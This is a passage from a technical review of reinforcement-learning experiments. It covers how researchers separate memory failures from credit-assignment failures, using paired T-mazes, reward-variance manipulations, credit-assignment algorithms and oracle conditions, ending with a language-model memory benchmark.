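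The two image-based tasks provide weaker evidence because the transformer did not pass the memory test. Its success rate in Passive Visual Match was close to chance at long delays, so poor memory could also have contributed to its failure in key-to-door. The reward for matching the colour also becomes a smaller share of the total as the middle phase gets longer and the agent collects more apples. The transformer earned much higher returns than the LSTM by collecting more apples, but it was only slightly better at matching colours. At length 1,000, about 30% of the LSTM runs broke down numerically, and Ni and colleagues left them out of the plots.

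These two tasks are also less closely matched than the T-mazes, because only colour matching requires memory for the final choice. The version of colour matching in which the agent must find the colour itself would have been a closer match. The case for separating memory from credit assignment in these experiments therefore depends mainly on the T-mazes.

### Changing only the memory network

Le, Do and colleagues (2024) report in *Stable Hadamard Memory* that a better memory network helps an agent learn key-to-door, which suggests that credit assignment isn't entirely separate from memory. They compared their new memory network with six others, including GPT-2, and kept the learning algorithm and training procedure the same.

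Their network stores information in a matrix M, which it updates at each step t:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ⊙ Cₜ + Uₜ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the matching entries of two matrices. Uₜ adds new information, while Cₜ weakens or strengthens what is already there. Everything the network stored at the start of a delay is multiplied once per step. Over 250 steps, a constant multiplier of 0.98 would leave only about 0.6% of an entry, and a constant 1.02 would increase it about 140-fold. Le and colleagues therefore compute Cₜ from the current input, which lets the network keep some entries and erase others. They also vary its parameters at random from step to step to keep the product of the multipliers close to 1 on average.

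The same product also scales the training signal sent back to the step where the network stored the information. A network that preserves a memory better can therefore also be easier to train to store it, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from retention or from learning.

Le and colleagues tested middle phases of 250 and 500 steps, training each network in three runs of 2 million steps. Stable Hadamard Memory solved Passive Visual Match perfectly at both lengths. The next best network, Fast and Forgetful Memory, succeeded in 77% of episodes at 250 steps and 25% at 500. In key-to-door, Le and colleagues describe Stable Hadamard Memory's success rate as high, while none of the other networks learned anything meaningful.

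This contradicts any general claim that a better memory network can't help with long-term credit assignment, but not Ni and colleagues' narrower finding about GPT-2, which failed key-to-door here too. Fast and Forgetful Memory shows a pattern similar to the transformer's in the T-mazes. At 250 steps it remembered the colour in most episodes but did not learn to fetch the key, so a fairly good memory was evidently not enough.

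Memory can help with key-to-door because the agent needs it to predict the reward. Suppose an agent picks up the key by accident in 20% of episodes and always walks to the door, the prize is worth 1 point, and there is no discounting. If the agent can't remember whether it has the key, it predicts 0.2 points in the last room in every episode. One-step value updates carry this same prediction back through the middle phase whether or not the key was taken, so the agent learns no advantage in picking up the key. An agent that remembers predicts 1 point with the key and 0 without it, so the updates can carry the difference back to the pickup.

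Not every gap in memory has this effect. Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sliding Windows*, give an example in a T-maze with three identical corridor squares. Their agent remembers the cue but can't tell which of the three squares it is on, so it gives all of them the same average value:

(γ + γ² + γ³)/3

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this average is about 0.81, while the true value of the first square is 0.73. This error is harmless because the best move is the same on all three squares, but forgetting the key does harm because it hides the difference between a good early action and a bad one.

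Le and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with separate demands for memory and credit assignment. Three runs per network are too few to show how reliable the improvement is, and the success rate does not show whether the improvement came from better reward predictions or from easier training.

Changing the learning method can also solve key-to-door. *Decision Transformer* (2021) reports that agents learned near-optimal paths from recordings of random movement when their training used the outcome of each episode. One method imitated only the successful episodes, all of which included picking up the key. Methods based on step-by-step value updates struggled with the same data. *Look Back* reports success in a 43-step version using a learned model of what would have happened after different actions. Since both a better memory and a better learning method can help, the success of a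 remedy isn't enough to show why the original agent failed.

### Newer versions of the pair

The 2023 scores are no longer a good guide to what LSTMs can do in these mazes. In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents in modified versions of both T-mazes, with corridor lengths from 200 to 600. They compared an LSTM and GPT-2 with MATE, a network that computes a vector for each step and uses the sum of these vectors as its memory.

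MATE and GPT-2 solved the passive maze at every length, while the LSTM's performance declined as the corridor grew. In the active maze, MATE still did well, but GPT-2 earned less than in the passive maze. The LSTM kept up with MATE as far as length 400 and declined at 600. An LSTM can therefore learn to seek and use a cue over a longer distance than the 250 steps at which Ni and colleagues' agents failed.

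Hwang and colleagues changed too many things at once to show why. They used 80,000 training episodes, 20 times as many as Ni and colleagues list for the active maze. With the same rule for random moves, an agent at length 400 that preferred another first move would still go left by chance in about 45 of the 72,000 episodes after the early exploration, which is far more practice with the cue than in the 2023 setup. The agents could also see their coordinates, so they did not have to work out their position from past moves.

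Hwang and colleagues made other changes to the active maze that affected the choice to seek the cue. They blocked movement toward the junction on the first step, showed a false cue at the starting position, and replaced the schedule with a penalty based on each move, so the agent was penalized immediately for stepping away from the junction. Their scores are the best of two runs, so they show what each network can achieve but not how often it does. The LSTM's returns fell with length in the passive maze, which is odd for a matched pair because it did well in the active maze up to length 400, where it also had to remember the cue. Chance differences between runs or the changed rules could explain this.

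Other recent comparisons also give mixed rankings of memory networks. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, an LSTM succeeded in most of the chained T-mazes, while GTrXL, a transformer with added gates, failed where the agent had to replace an old cue with a new one. *RLBenchNet* (2025) reports nearly the opposite ranking in MiniGrid memory tasks, where GTrXL did well on the long ones and the LSTM did not. The two studies used different tasks and training procedures, so they don't support a general ranking.

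*RLBenchNet* also includes a network with the opposite strengths to the 2023 transformer. The original Mamba, a recurrent design, did well at DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. But it learned nothing useful in a demanding memory maze, where its successor Mamba-2 scored about 0.96. This suggests that an agent can learn a sequence of useful actions without a good long-term memory. However, DoorKey and the memory maze are not a matched pair, so other differences between them could also be responsible.

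The passive maze has also become a less demanding test of retention for newer networks. *Decision Titan* (2026) reports that a transformer with an added long-term memory solved a small T-maze after the cue had left its five-step input window, while a standard transformer with the same window failed. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents that store only two observations and learn which one to discard when a new one arrives. After training in passive mazes of length 16, the agents turned correctly every time in mazes of length 1 million. Training in a short maze avoids the difficulty of learning over a long delay, so the longer test measures retention more directly.

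Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested this method in an active maze, with 20 training runs, where it did as well as an agent with a much larger store. They measured how often the cue was missing from the store, how often the agent saw the cue without storing it, and how often it discarded a cue it had stored. In the active maze, these counts can distinguish an agent that never sought the cue from one that found it and lost it, even if both guess at the junction. These counts are possible because the store contains whole observations that an experimenter can read directly, whereas an LSTM's memory is a list of numbers with no labelled entry for the cue.

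## Changing the reward during the delay while the memory demand stays the same

The paired T-mazes change what the agent must do at the start of an episode. An experimenter can instead keep the start, the delay and the final choice the same and change only the rewards the agent earns during the delay. If making those rewards more variable stops an agent from fetching a key, forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the agent still has to remember the same thing for the same length of time. Hung and colleagues used this method in work they posted as a preprint in 2018 and published in *Nature Communications* in 2019.

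### Three tasks with the same delay

All three tasks have a five-second opening phase, thirty seconds of collecting apples and a short final phase. One is key-to-door, and the other two involve matching colours. In Active Visual Match the agent has to look for the coloured square, while in Passive Visual Match it starts in a corridor facing the square.

Passive Visual Match mainly tests memory, because the reward comes within seconds of the choice. Key-to-door mainly tests credit assignment, and Active Visual Match requires both.

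Hung and colleagues compared an LSTM agent with two agents that also have an external memory. At each step of the episode, these two agents compress what they see into a list of 200 numbers and write it to a new row of the memory. To recall something, they produce a search vector and retrieve a weighted average of the rows that match it best. The simpler agent is called LSTM+Mem. The other, the Reconstructive Memory Agent (RMA), also learns to reconstruct the image, the last reward and the last action from each list, which trains it to store what it saw even before any reward has shown that the information is useful. Later steps never overwrite earlier rows, so a long delay can't erase what the RMA stored, but it can still store a poor description or search for the wrong thing.

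With no apple phase, all three agents learned to choose the matching colour in Passive Visual Match. With thirty seconds of apples, only the RMA solved the task, and the LSTM agent scored about as well as guessing. The LSTM agent could evidently see the colours and reach the pads, so this looks like a memory failure, although the agent may never have learned to store the colour over a long delay. The RMA needed roughly the same number of training episodes for every delay from 0 to 60 seconds. When the final phase began at step 526, the RMA's search gave most weight to the opening steps, when the agent was facing the square.

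The RMA solved the passive task with a discount factor of 0.96, which gives almost no weight to rewards more than a few seconds away. Higher discount factors made it perform worse, presumably because they add the variable apple reward to the training signal but nothing the task requires.

### Varying what the apples pay

The apple phase takes place on a square with 120 free positions, each with a 0.3 probability of having an apple. An agent that collects everything gets 36 apples on average. At 5 points per apple, the variance of the total is 120 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 5² = 630, which is a standard deviation of about 25 points, while the reward that depends on the opening phase is only 10 points.

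Hung and colleagues also made a version in which they could change the variance of the total apple reward without changing its average. Each apple pays r points with probability 1/r and otherwise nothing. The average total is 36 points for any r, while the variance is 36 × (r − 0.3). For r = 1, 3, 6 and 10, they list variances of 25, 100, 196 and 361, which appear to be squares of rounded standard deviations. An apple's average value stays the same, so the best behaviour in this phase does too.

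| Task | Apple reward | Agent and discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive Visual Match | 5 points each, variance 630 | RMA, 0.96 | Solves the task |
| Active Visual Match | None | RMA, close to 1 | Solves the task |
| Active Visual Match | 1 point each, variance 25 | RMA, 0.998 | Learns slowly |
| Active Visual Match | 5 points each, variance 630 | RMA, 0.96 | About 4.5 points; guessing gives 3.25 |
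| Key-to-door | Average 36 points, variance 25 | LSTM, 1 | Solves the task |
| Key-to-door | Average 36 points, variance 100 to 361 | LSTM, 1 | Gets the prize less often as variance grows |

In Active Visual Match without apple rewards, the RMA found the square, remembered its colour and chose the right pad, so it had every ability the task requires. When each apple was worth 5 points, it no longer learned to look for the square. Hung and colleagues fixed the square in one of three places and recorded the RMA's movements over ten episodes for each. It wandered at random, which suggests that its score of 4.5 came from episodes in which it happened to see the square.

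Removing the apple reward may change more than the training signal. An agent that earns nothing from apples has no reason to collect them, so it may spend the thirty seconds differently and see different things. Changing only the variance of the apple reward avoids most of this problem. However, each agent receives its last reward as part of its input, so more variable rewards also put more variable numbers into its memory, which could make the colour harder to retain or find.

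Key-to-door is less open to this objection, because the agent should walk to the door whatever it remembers. When the apple rewards varied least, an LSTM agent with no external memory learned to fetch the key, so it could evidently find the key by chance often enough to learn from it and could carry out the moves. When the rewards varied more around the same average, it collected the prize less often. A badly chosen learning rate doesn't seem to be the reason, because the researchers tried five rates on the noisiest version, with a discount factor of 0.998, and the one they were already using worked best.

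One version of key-to-door tested whether the size of the apple reward matters separately from its variability. Every episode had exactly 36 apples worth 5 points each. This slowed the LSTM agent's learning at first, because the agent's total apple reward still varied while it was learning to collect them all. The standard version, with the same average but a variable number of apples, disrupted learning much more.

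### Why unrelated rewards hide an early action

These agents learn by a *policy gradient* method, which makes an action more likely when the return that follows is higher than expected and less likely when it is lower. The effect of the apples averages out over many episodes, but in a single episode, collecting more or fewer apples than expected can make whatever the agent did in the opening phase more or less likely.

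Hung and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. Let Δθ be the change that one episode's training makes to the policy because of actions in the opening phase. With no discounting,

SNR ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / (Var[apple reward] × C + Var[Δθ without apples])

The numerator is the squared size of the average change, which is the useful signal. C depends on the policy but not on the rewards. When the apple variance dominates the denominator, doubling that variance halves the ratio. Averaging over twice as many independent episodes doubles the ratio, so an agent can compensate for noise with more experience. The derivation assumes that the agent collects apples equally well whatever happened in the opening phase.

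A simplified calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a researcher compares n episodes in which the agent took the key with n in which it didn't, and that the agent always walks to the door. The average returns differ by the prize d, and the standard error of that difference is √(2 × variance / n). For the difference to be twice its standard error,

n = 8 × variance / d²

With a 10-point prize, a variance of 25 requires 2 episodes of each kind, 361 requires about 29, and 630 requires about 50. A learning agent needs many more because it takes about 75 actions in the opening phase, doesn't know which of them matter, and at first touches the key only occasionally.

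Discounting is a common way to reduce such noise, but it reduces the prize by a larger proportion than the unrelated apple reward that hides it. Over the 450 steps of the apple phase, a discount factor of 0.96 leaves almost nothing of the prize. A factor of 0.998 leaves about 41% of it, but apples collected at a steady rate keep about two-thirds of their value on average because they come sooner.

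Noise is only one way a delay can prevent learning. The LSTM agent with a discount factor of 1 learned from the actual sum of later rewards, so information about the prize didn't have to travel back one step at a time. In *Decision Transformer*, step-by-step value updates struggled on a key-to-door task even though its middle room was empty. Removing the distractor rewards therefore tests for one cause of credit-assignment failure, and an agent that still fails may have another.

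### Temporal Value Transport

If the RMA can remember but can't assign credit, repairing only its credit assignment should make it look for the square and fetch the key. Hung and colleagues tested this with an algorithm called Temporal Value Transport (TVT). It uses the agent's memory searches to decide which past steps deserve credit for a later reward:

1. At each step of an episode, the agent searches its memory with a certain strength. TVT considers only searches above a fixed threshold.
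2. It ignores searches that mainly recall the last 25 steps, since ordinary training can connect events that close together. The number 25 comes from 1/(1 − γ), with γ = 0.96.
3. From each unbroken run of strong searches, it selects the strongest, at step t′.
4. It takes the agent's prediction of future reward at the next step, V(t′+1), which is the first prediction to include what the search recalled.
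5. It adds part of this prediction to the reward at each step t that is more than 25 steps earlier: rₜ ← rₜ + α × w(t) × V(t′+1). Here w(t) is the weight the search gave to step t, and α is 0.9.
6. The agent then trains as usual on the altered rewards.

Suppose the agent stands at the door with the key and predicts 8 points, and half the weight of its search is on the step when it picked up the key. TVT adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6 points to that step. Even with a discount factor of 0.96, an action ten steps before the pickup gains about 2.4 points of return. In an episode without the key, the agent predicts almost nothing at the door, so TVT adds almost nothing. The discount factor still reduces the reward from distant apples to nearly zero, so most of the apple reward drops out.

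With TVT, the agent reliably looked for the square in Active Visual Match with 5-point apples, and it learned faster than the plain RMA did when apples gave no reward. It also learned with a 60-second apple phase. In the standard key-to-door task, it was the only agent that reliably picked up the key. The returns it learned from in the opening phase had almost a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted returns in the same episodes.

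This comparison is strong evidence about why the RMA failed. The two agents have the same network and memory, and the RMA also failed with TVT's discount factor. Apart from a tiny penalty on strong searches, they differ only in which past steps receive reward. According to Hung and colleagues, the plain RMA also learned to recall at the door whether it had taken the key, in order to predict the prize. But it never used that information to reinforce picking up the key. TVT did about as well as the RMA on many ordinary tasks and slightly worse on one that needs memory but no long-term credit assignment, so its advantage here wasn't a general improvement in learning.

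TVT is hard to interpret as a test because it relies on memory to assign credit. If it restores key-seeking, the agent's memory must already be good enough to identify the pickup. If it doesn't, the fault could be in either memory or credit assignment, because an agent that recalls the wrong moment will credit the wrong action. TVT also can't help an agent that never finds the key by chance. It never activated in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must discover a long sequence of actions before earning any reward. Even successful key-seeking doesn't show whether the agent foresees the door or only repeats actions that training reinforced.

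Failing to gather information can also be hard to separate from failing to use it, as in the Latent Information Acquisition task. In the opening phase, touching any of three objects reveals whether it is good or bad. After the apples, touching a good object earns 20 points and touching a bad one loses 10. Agents without TVT touched all three objects at the end and averaged 15 points, the same as an agent with no memory would get by touching all three. Movement records show that the RMA usually went to the same corner in the opening phase and touched only about one object. Missing information explains much of its low score, but probably not all. If half the objects are bad, avoiding the bad ones it had already touched would have added about 5 points, so it also seems to have made little use of the information it gathered.

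### Assigning credit without the agent's own recall

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, assign credit without depending on what the agent chooses to recall. During training, their method keeps a record of every state s so far in the episode and learns to explain each reward as

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × Σ c(sₖ), summed over all earlier steps k

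The term b is the part of the reward that the current state explains, and c is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g, between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter for the current reward. The reward for collecting an apple doesn't depend on earlier states, so b can account for it. The reward at the door depends on whether the agent took the key, so c becomes large for the state in which the agent takes it. The method then adds c, called a *synthetic return*, to the agent's reward as soon as the agent enters that state.

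Calculating c for a new state requires only that state. Learning c requires the record of earlier states, but the agent doesn't have to recall the key later in the episode to receive credit for it. The method therefore doesn't depend on the agent's own memory searches, as TVT does. It also avoids TVT's requirement that the key and the door be in the same segment of training data, which Raposo and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

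The test of synthetic returns used a grid version of key-to-door, with 15 steps to find the key, 60 to collect apples worth 1 point each, and up to 10 to open a door worth 5. IMPALA alone learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key consistently. With synthetic returns added, it learned to do both, and in the episodes examined, c rose sharply when the agent picked up the key.

In one variant, opening the door gave no reward, but the agent lost a point for every step in the last phase. Opening the door ended the episode, so the key still let the agent avoid further losses. The agent learned to fetch the key, and c again rose at the pickup. In another variant, the agent lost 1 point for opening the door with a yellow key, 2 for opening it with a red key, and 5 for leaving it closed. It learned to take the yellow key. In both variants, the method credited an action for making a later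 outcome less bad, even though opening the door gave no positive reward.

Two further experiments by Raposo and colleagues isolate credit assignment more directly. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. IMPALA learned the game easily when each catch earned 1 point immediately. When the points for all 20 balls came at the end of the episode, it averaged 13 catches after 200 million steps, while the agent with synthetic returns learned to catch all 20 within 60 million. The ball and paddle stay visible and the movements are the same in both versions, so neither forgetting the ball nor a lack of skill can explain why IMPALA did worse when the points were delayed.

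In the other experiment, the agent moves along a row of states, and visiting a particular one leads to a reward after the agent has finished moving. The researchers set the discount factor to 0 at the transition to the reward, so ordinary training couldn't carry information back across it. IMPALA therefore failed, while the version with synthetic returns succeeded.

The method assumes that earlier states matter for only a few later rewards. It also doesn't determine which state gets credit when several predict the same reward. For example, if the agent always passed a particular wall on its way to the key, c could also credit the wall. An improvement would still suggest that credit assignment was the problem, but the size of c wouldn't prove which action caused the reward.

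### Removing luck from the training signal

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduces two versions of key-to-door that differ only in how predictable the apples' value is. Both have ten apples and a 1-point prize behind the door. In the low-variance version, every apple is worth 1 point. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 point or all worth 10, chosen at random.

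A standard actor-critic agent, which learns a policy together with an estimate of expected return, solved the low-variance version perfectly. In the high-variance version, it needed about 3 billion steps to open the door in 80% of episodes, so an experimenter who stopped training much earlier would have recorded a failure. If the two apple values are equally likely, an agent that collects all ten apples earns either 10 or 100 points from them, which gives a variance of 2,025. By the simplified formula above, detecting a 1-point prize against that noise takes 16,200 episodes of each kind.

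The researchers' remedy is to estimate how lucky an episode was and compare its return with what the agent could have expected given that luck. A second network reads the whole episode afterwards and produces a summary Φ. Training then judges each action by

G − V(X, Φ)

where G is the actual return, X is what the agent knew when it acted and V is the expected return given both X and Φ. In key-to-door, Φ can include the value of the apples.

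Suppose the agent takes the key in half the episodes and always collects every apple. Without Φ, its expected return is 55.5 points. If it takes the key and the apples pay 1 point each, it earns 11, so training treats the pickup as 44.5 points worse than expected. If the apples pay 10 each, it earns 101, and training treats the pickup as 45.5 points better than expected. If Φ includes the apple value, the expected returns are 10.5 and 100.5, and taking the key is half a point better than expected in both cases.

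Φ must not reveal which action the agent took. If it did, V would already include the prize whenever the agent had the key, and the pickup would get no credit. The method therefore trains another network to predict the action from X and Φ, and penalises Φ for any information that improves the prediction beyond what X and the policy already give. When Φ adds no such information at all, the comparison stays correct on average, and its variance is never higher than without Φ.

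With this method, the agent learned the high-variance version quickly and consistently, and it did as well as the standard agent in the low-variance version. The network that produces Φ is used only during training, so the improvement, unlike TVT's, doesn't require the agent to search its memory for the key. Two older hindsight methods did worse, struggling with both the door and the apples even in the low-variance version. The failure of one credit-assignment method is therefore poor evidence that credit assignment isn't the problem.

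*Look Back* applies a similar idea with a learned model of the environment. An ordinary model evaluates another action by simulating a new future, where chance events may differ. The *Look Back* model instead edits the recorded episode to predict what would have happened with the same chance events. In Mesnard and colleagues' high-variance task, an ordinary model might compare a real episode worth 101 points with a simulated one worth 10, while a perfect edit of the real episode without the key would be worth 100. The *Look Back* model can learn from pairs of simulated outcomes that share the same randomness. Where such pairs aren't available, the method estimates the randomness behind a recorded outcome and reuses it.

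Other recent work checks credit assignment in smaller key-and-door tasks. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) analyses a 13-step solution to DoorKey and gives the key pickup about as much credit as opening the door five steps later, although the pickup earns no immediate reward. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a one-dimensional world with a key at one end and a door at the other, simple enough that the correct credit for every action can be calculated. Such tasks can show whether a method credits the right action, but without a distractor phase they don't test whether it still does so when there are unrelated rewards.

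*Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) provides a useful version of the key-to-door task. The delay is 90 steps of apple collecting, and the experimenter can set the mean and variance of each apple's reward separately. The agent can always see whether it has the key, so it doesn't need to remember the pickup even to predict the reward at the door. If it fails only when the apple rewards vary more, forgetting the key can't be the reason.

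## Supplying the missing cue or the missing plan

Letting an agent always see whether it has the key rules out forgetting, and a similar change can test what an agent lacks. An experimenter measures how often the agent succeeds on the normal task, then supplies one thing it may lack, such as the cue or the right sequence of steps, and measures again. If showing the cue again at the junction raises the success rate from 50% to nearly 100%, the agent could evidently reach the junction and use the cue, and lacked only the cue. Researchers call a condition that supplies the correct memory or plan an *oracle condition*.

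### A T-maze with the cue always in view

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces POBAX, a set of tasks for agents that can't see everything they need. One of them is Bakker's T-maze with a corridor of length 10. Each observation has four digits, two of which are for the cue. These two show the cue only on the starting square in the normal version, but all the way to the junction in the fully observed version. The correct turn earns 4 points and the wrong one loses 0.1, as in Bakker's original.

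The researchers trained a memoryless agent on each version. On the normal version they also trained three agents with memory: a recurrent network, the same network with an extra training term designed for partially observable tasks, and a Transformer that keeps some of its internal results from earlier steps. All the agents trained for a million steps with the same policy gradient method. The researchers chose the learning rate and other settings in trial runs, then trained each agent 30 times from different random starting points.

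Tao and colleagues plot the scores as learning curves and don't list final values. They report that across POBAX, all three agents with memory did better than the memoryless agent and worse than the one with fuller information. The two ends of the scale follow from the rules of the maze. An agent that walks straight to the junction and always turns correctly gets a return of 4 × γ¹¹, where γ is the discount factor. One that walks straight there and guesses averages 1.95 × γ¹¹. With a γ of 0.99, these returns are about 3.58 and 1.75. An agent that walks straight there and turns correctly with probability p closes a fraction 2p − 1 of the gap between the guessing return and the perfect one, so 90% correct turns close 80% of it.

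The gap between the memoryless and fully observed agents measures how much a learner of this kind gains from the hidden information. Tao and colleagues call a task *memory-improvable* when the gap is large. If the gap is small, better memory can't raise the score much, and the agent's failures probably have another cause.

A large gap shows that memory could help, but not why a particular recurrent agent falls short. The fully observed agent is a useful comparison because it waits just as long for its reward. If it solves the maze and the recurrent agent doesn't, the delay alone can't be the reason. But the recurrent agent also has to learn from the late reward that the cue is worth storing, which the fully observed agent never has to learn.

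The comparison also assumes that the agents differ only in what they can see. In some of Tao and colleagues' simulated walking tasks, recurrent agents that couldn't see their joint speeds did better than memoryless agents that could see everything, so the type of network evidently mattered more than the missing information. In a rock-sampling task, the researchers gave the agent with fuller information a recurrent network too, because it learned better that way. A cleaner test in the T-maze would show the cue throughout to the same recurrent network that had failed when the cue disappeared.

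An experimenter can also supply too much information. POBAX includes a version of the game Battleship in which the agent normally learns only whether its last shot hit. Showing the agent a grid of all its past hits and misses gives it what a perfect memory would contain, but if the grid also shows the ships, it gives information that no memory could provide. Similarly, if the cue in the active T-maze is visible from the first step, the agent no longer needs to look for it, so success could come from removing either the memory demand or the need to seek the cue. Keeping the cue hidden until the agent finds it, and visible from then on, removes only the memory demand.

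### A constructed example with two kinds of help

Two kinds of help can separate memory failure from credit-assignment failure in the active T-maze. One keeps the cue in view once the agent has found it. The other gives the agent a small reward as soon as it reaches the cue. Training with neither, either one, or both gives four conditions. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the design. Each column of correct turns assumes that the agent has only one of the two failures and always reaches the junction.

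| Help during training | Memory failure: correct turns | Memory failure: visits to the cue | Credit failure: correct turns | Credit failure: visits to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | under 0.01 |
| Cue stays visible once found | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 | under 0.01 |
| Immediate reward for finding the cue | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

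Both agents guess without help and succeed with both kinds of help, so only the two conditions with a single kind of help distinguish them. The agent that forgets succeeds when the cue stays in view, while the agent that never learned to make the detour succeeds when the reward is immediate. An agent with both failures would score about 0.50 in the first three conditions and 0.99 in the last. An agent that still guessed with both kinds of help would have some other problem, such as being unable to connect the cue with the turn.

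The immediate reward has to be the same for both cues, or the agent could use its size to decide which way to turn. The agent should also receive it only once per episode, or it could learn to return to the cue repeatedly. The experimenter should count correct turns instead of total reward, because the extra reward would raise the total even if the agent still guessed. These conditions leave the best policy unchanged, since visiting the cue was already the best first move.

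We need the visit rates to interpret the 0.50 scores. An agent may still score 0.50 when it is rewarded for finding the cue. If it visits the cue in 99% of episodes, it sees the cue and then fails to use it. If it visits in 1%, the reward was too small or the agent never came across it, and the experiment hasn't tested its memory. Visit rates also matter when the cue stays in view. An agent that scores 0.50 without visiting the cue is failing to seek it. If an agent scores 0.50 with the cue in front of it at the junction, extra memory won't fix the problem.

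Visit rates can also change while the agent's ability to assign credit stays the same. In the example, the forgetful agent visits the cue in 40% of episodes without help and in 97% when the cue stays in view. Without help, it can expect the same reward whether or not it visits, so its visit rate could settle almost anywhere. When the cue stays in view, visits lead to a higher reward, so the agent learns to make them. An experimenter who saw only the 40% rate might wrongly diagnose a credit-assignment failure.

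### Help during training and help at the test

The table describes agents that trained with the help. An experimenter can also train an agent without help and keep the cue in view only during the final test. The results can be very different. The forgetful agent in the example learned to visit the cue in only 40% of episodes. Even if it used a visible cue perfectly, its test score would be about 0.70:

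0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × ½ = 0.70

The agent would score 0.98 if it had trained with the cue in view, because it would also have learned to look for the cue. Researchers can supply the cue or plan during training to find out whether this kind of agent can learn the task once one demand is gone, or at the test to see whether a particular trained agent already has all the other abilities it needs.

A low score is harder to interpret when the cue is shown at the junction only during the test. The agent never saw the two together in training, so it may not respond to the combination. Its failure wouldn't prove that its memory was good. The experimenter could reduce this problem by occasionally showing the cue at the junction during training, but the agent might then learn to rely on the display instead of its memory.

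An immediate reward can't help during the test, because the agent has stopped learning by then. The nearest equivalent is to force its first move towards the cue. If the agent then turns correctly, it had the memory it needed and had only failed to learn the detour. If it turns the wrong way, the cause is still unclear, because an agent that almost never visited the cue in training had little chance to learn how to use it.

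### Supplied memories and supplied steps

These tests are easier to run with language-model agents, because an experimenter can put the missing information directly into the text the model reads. The model itself doesn't change, so the help comes during the test rather than during training.

In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first give an assistant the memories a task needs, then add an outline of the steps. Their benchmark, PraxisMemBench, follows 20 fictional users through 25 test sessions each with a personal assistant, 500 in total. In some sessions the assistant operates software tools, for example to return an order. In others it produces an *artifact*, such as a file or a saved note, or answers questions about how the user's life has changed. Later requests leave out details the user gave earlier, sometimes months before. Most tasks that require action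 depend on both personal facts and a procedure the user has explained.

In one session, a user asks the assistant to move the payment for a pending order from her personal card to the account that suits her work. The assistant has to remember what her work involves and what her procedure is, which is to check that the order is still pending and then look up the available payment methods. Three work cards are available, and only one fits her job in player safety and data protection.

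The task agent in every condition is the language model Qwen3.7-Plus. In the *Oracle* condition, it receives exactly the personal and procedural memories that the task requires. In the *Oracle-Action* condition, it also receives a scaffold that lists the necessary tools in order and identifies the sources of important inputs, such as a personal memory or the result of an earlier step. The scaffold doesn't contain the finished answer or the identifiers that the agent has to look up in the software. For comparison, the table includes two conditions without supplied memories. One uses PraxisMem, a memory system that Qin and colleagues trained. The other uses a long-context agent, which reads as much of the history as fits into 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

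| Condition | Tool sessions | Artifact sessions | Memory questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 21.46% | 30.26% | 30.71% |
| PraxisMem | 37.88% | 31.33% | 55.00% |
| Oracle: memories supplied | 83.90% | 77.42% | 99.29% |
| Oracle-Action: memories and scaffold supplied | 94.10% | 95.65% | 100% |

Supplying the memories raised success by about 46 percentage points over PraxisMem in both tool and artifact sessions, so most failures with PraxisMem came from not getting the right memories to the agent. The scaffold added another 10 points in tool sessions and 18 in artifact sessions, but less than 1 point on the memory questions, which require no sequence of actions. This pattern supports Qin and colleagues' conclusion that some errors arise after the agent has the right memories.

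The scaffold may have helped the agent apply its memories as well as order its actions, because it specifies which inputs come from personal memory and therefore where to use the facts the agent has been given. In artifact sessions, the score for including the right personal facts rose from 85.18% to 100%, even though the Oracle agent already had those facts.

The success measure also favours this kind of improvement. A tool or artifact session counts as successful if the agent scores at least 75% on each type of memory the session requires, even if it gets some steps wrong. The share of necessary tool steps the agent completed rose less, from 93.59% to 96.67%.

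The supplied memories can contain hints too. An agent given only the two or three memories relevant to a payment request doesn't have to work out which parts of a long history matter. If one of them describes the user's work in player safety, it points towards the right card. Part of the 46-point gain may therefore come from narrowing the choice. A fairer test of memory alone would mix the relevant facts with many true but irrelevant ones.

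The experiment also lacks one of the four combinations in a two-by-two design, because no agent received the scaffold without the memories. If the scaffold alone had raised PraxisMem's score, some of the failures attributed to memory might have come from poor planning. The size of the scaffold's effect is also uncertain, since each condition had only one run. The Oracle rates fit 155 artifact sessions, but no whole number of successes out of 155 gives 95.65%. The researchers excluded a few sessions from the success rates after a final check, so part of the rise could come from counting different sessions.

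The failure rate of agents given the right memories depends heavily on the task. Qin and colleagues collect results from other benchmarks with similar oracle conditions. In LongMemEval, which asks about past conversations, the best model answered 92.4% of questions correctly. In VitaBench 2.0, where agents have to act on users' preferences, no model exceeded 52.7% even when given the true preferences. A test of planning alone would also make every relevant state visible, so that the agent had nothing to remember.

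### Facts that come with their connections

Supplied information can also be better organised than anything the agent could have remembered. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests whether language models can follow how facts depend on one another in long fictional case files. The 24 files cover crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud, and each is 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. In a typical question, a laboratory sample turns out to be contaminated, and the model has to identify which conclusions fail and which still have independent support.

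A program builds each case as a graph that links every conclusion to its evidence, and a language model turns the graph into prose. In the oracle condition, the answering model receives the graph instead of the prose. Arya removed 190 of the 1,604 questions because models could often answer them without seeing the case, leaving 1,414.

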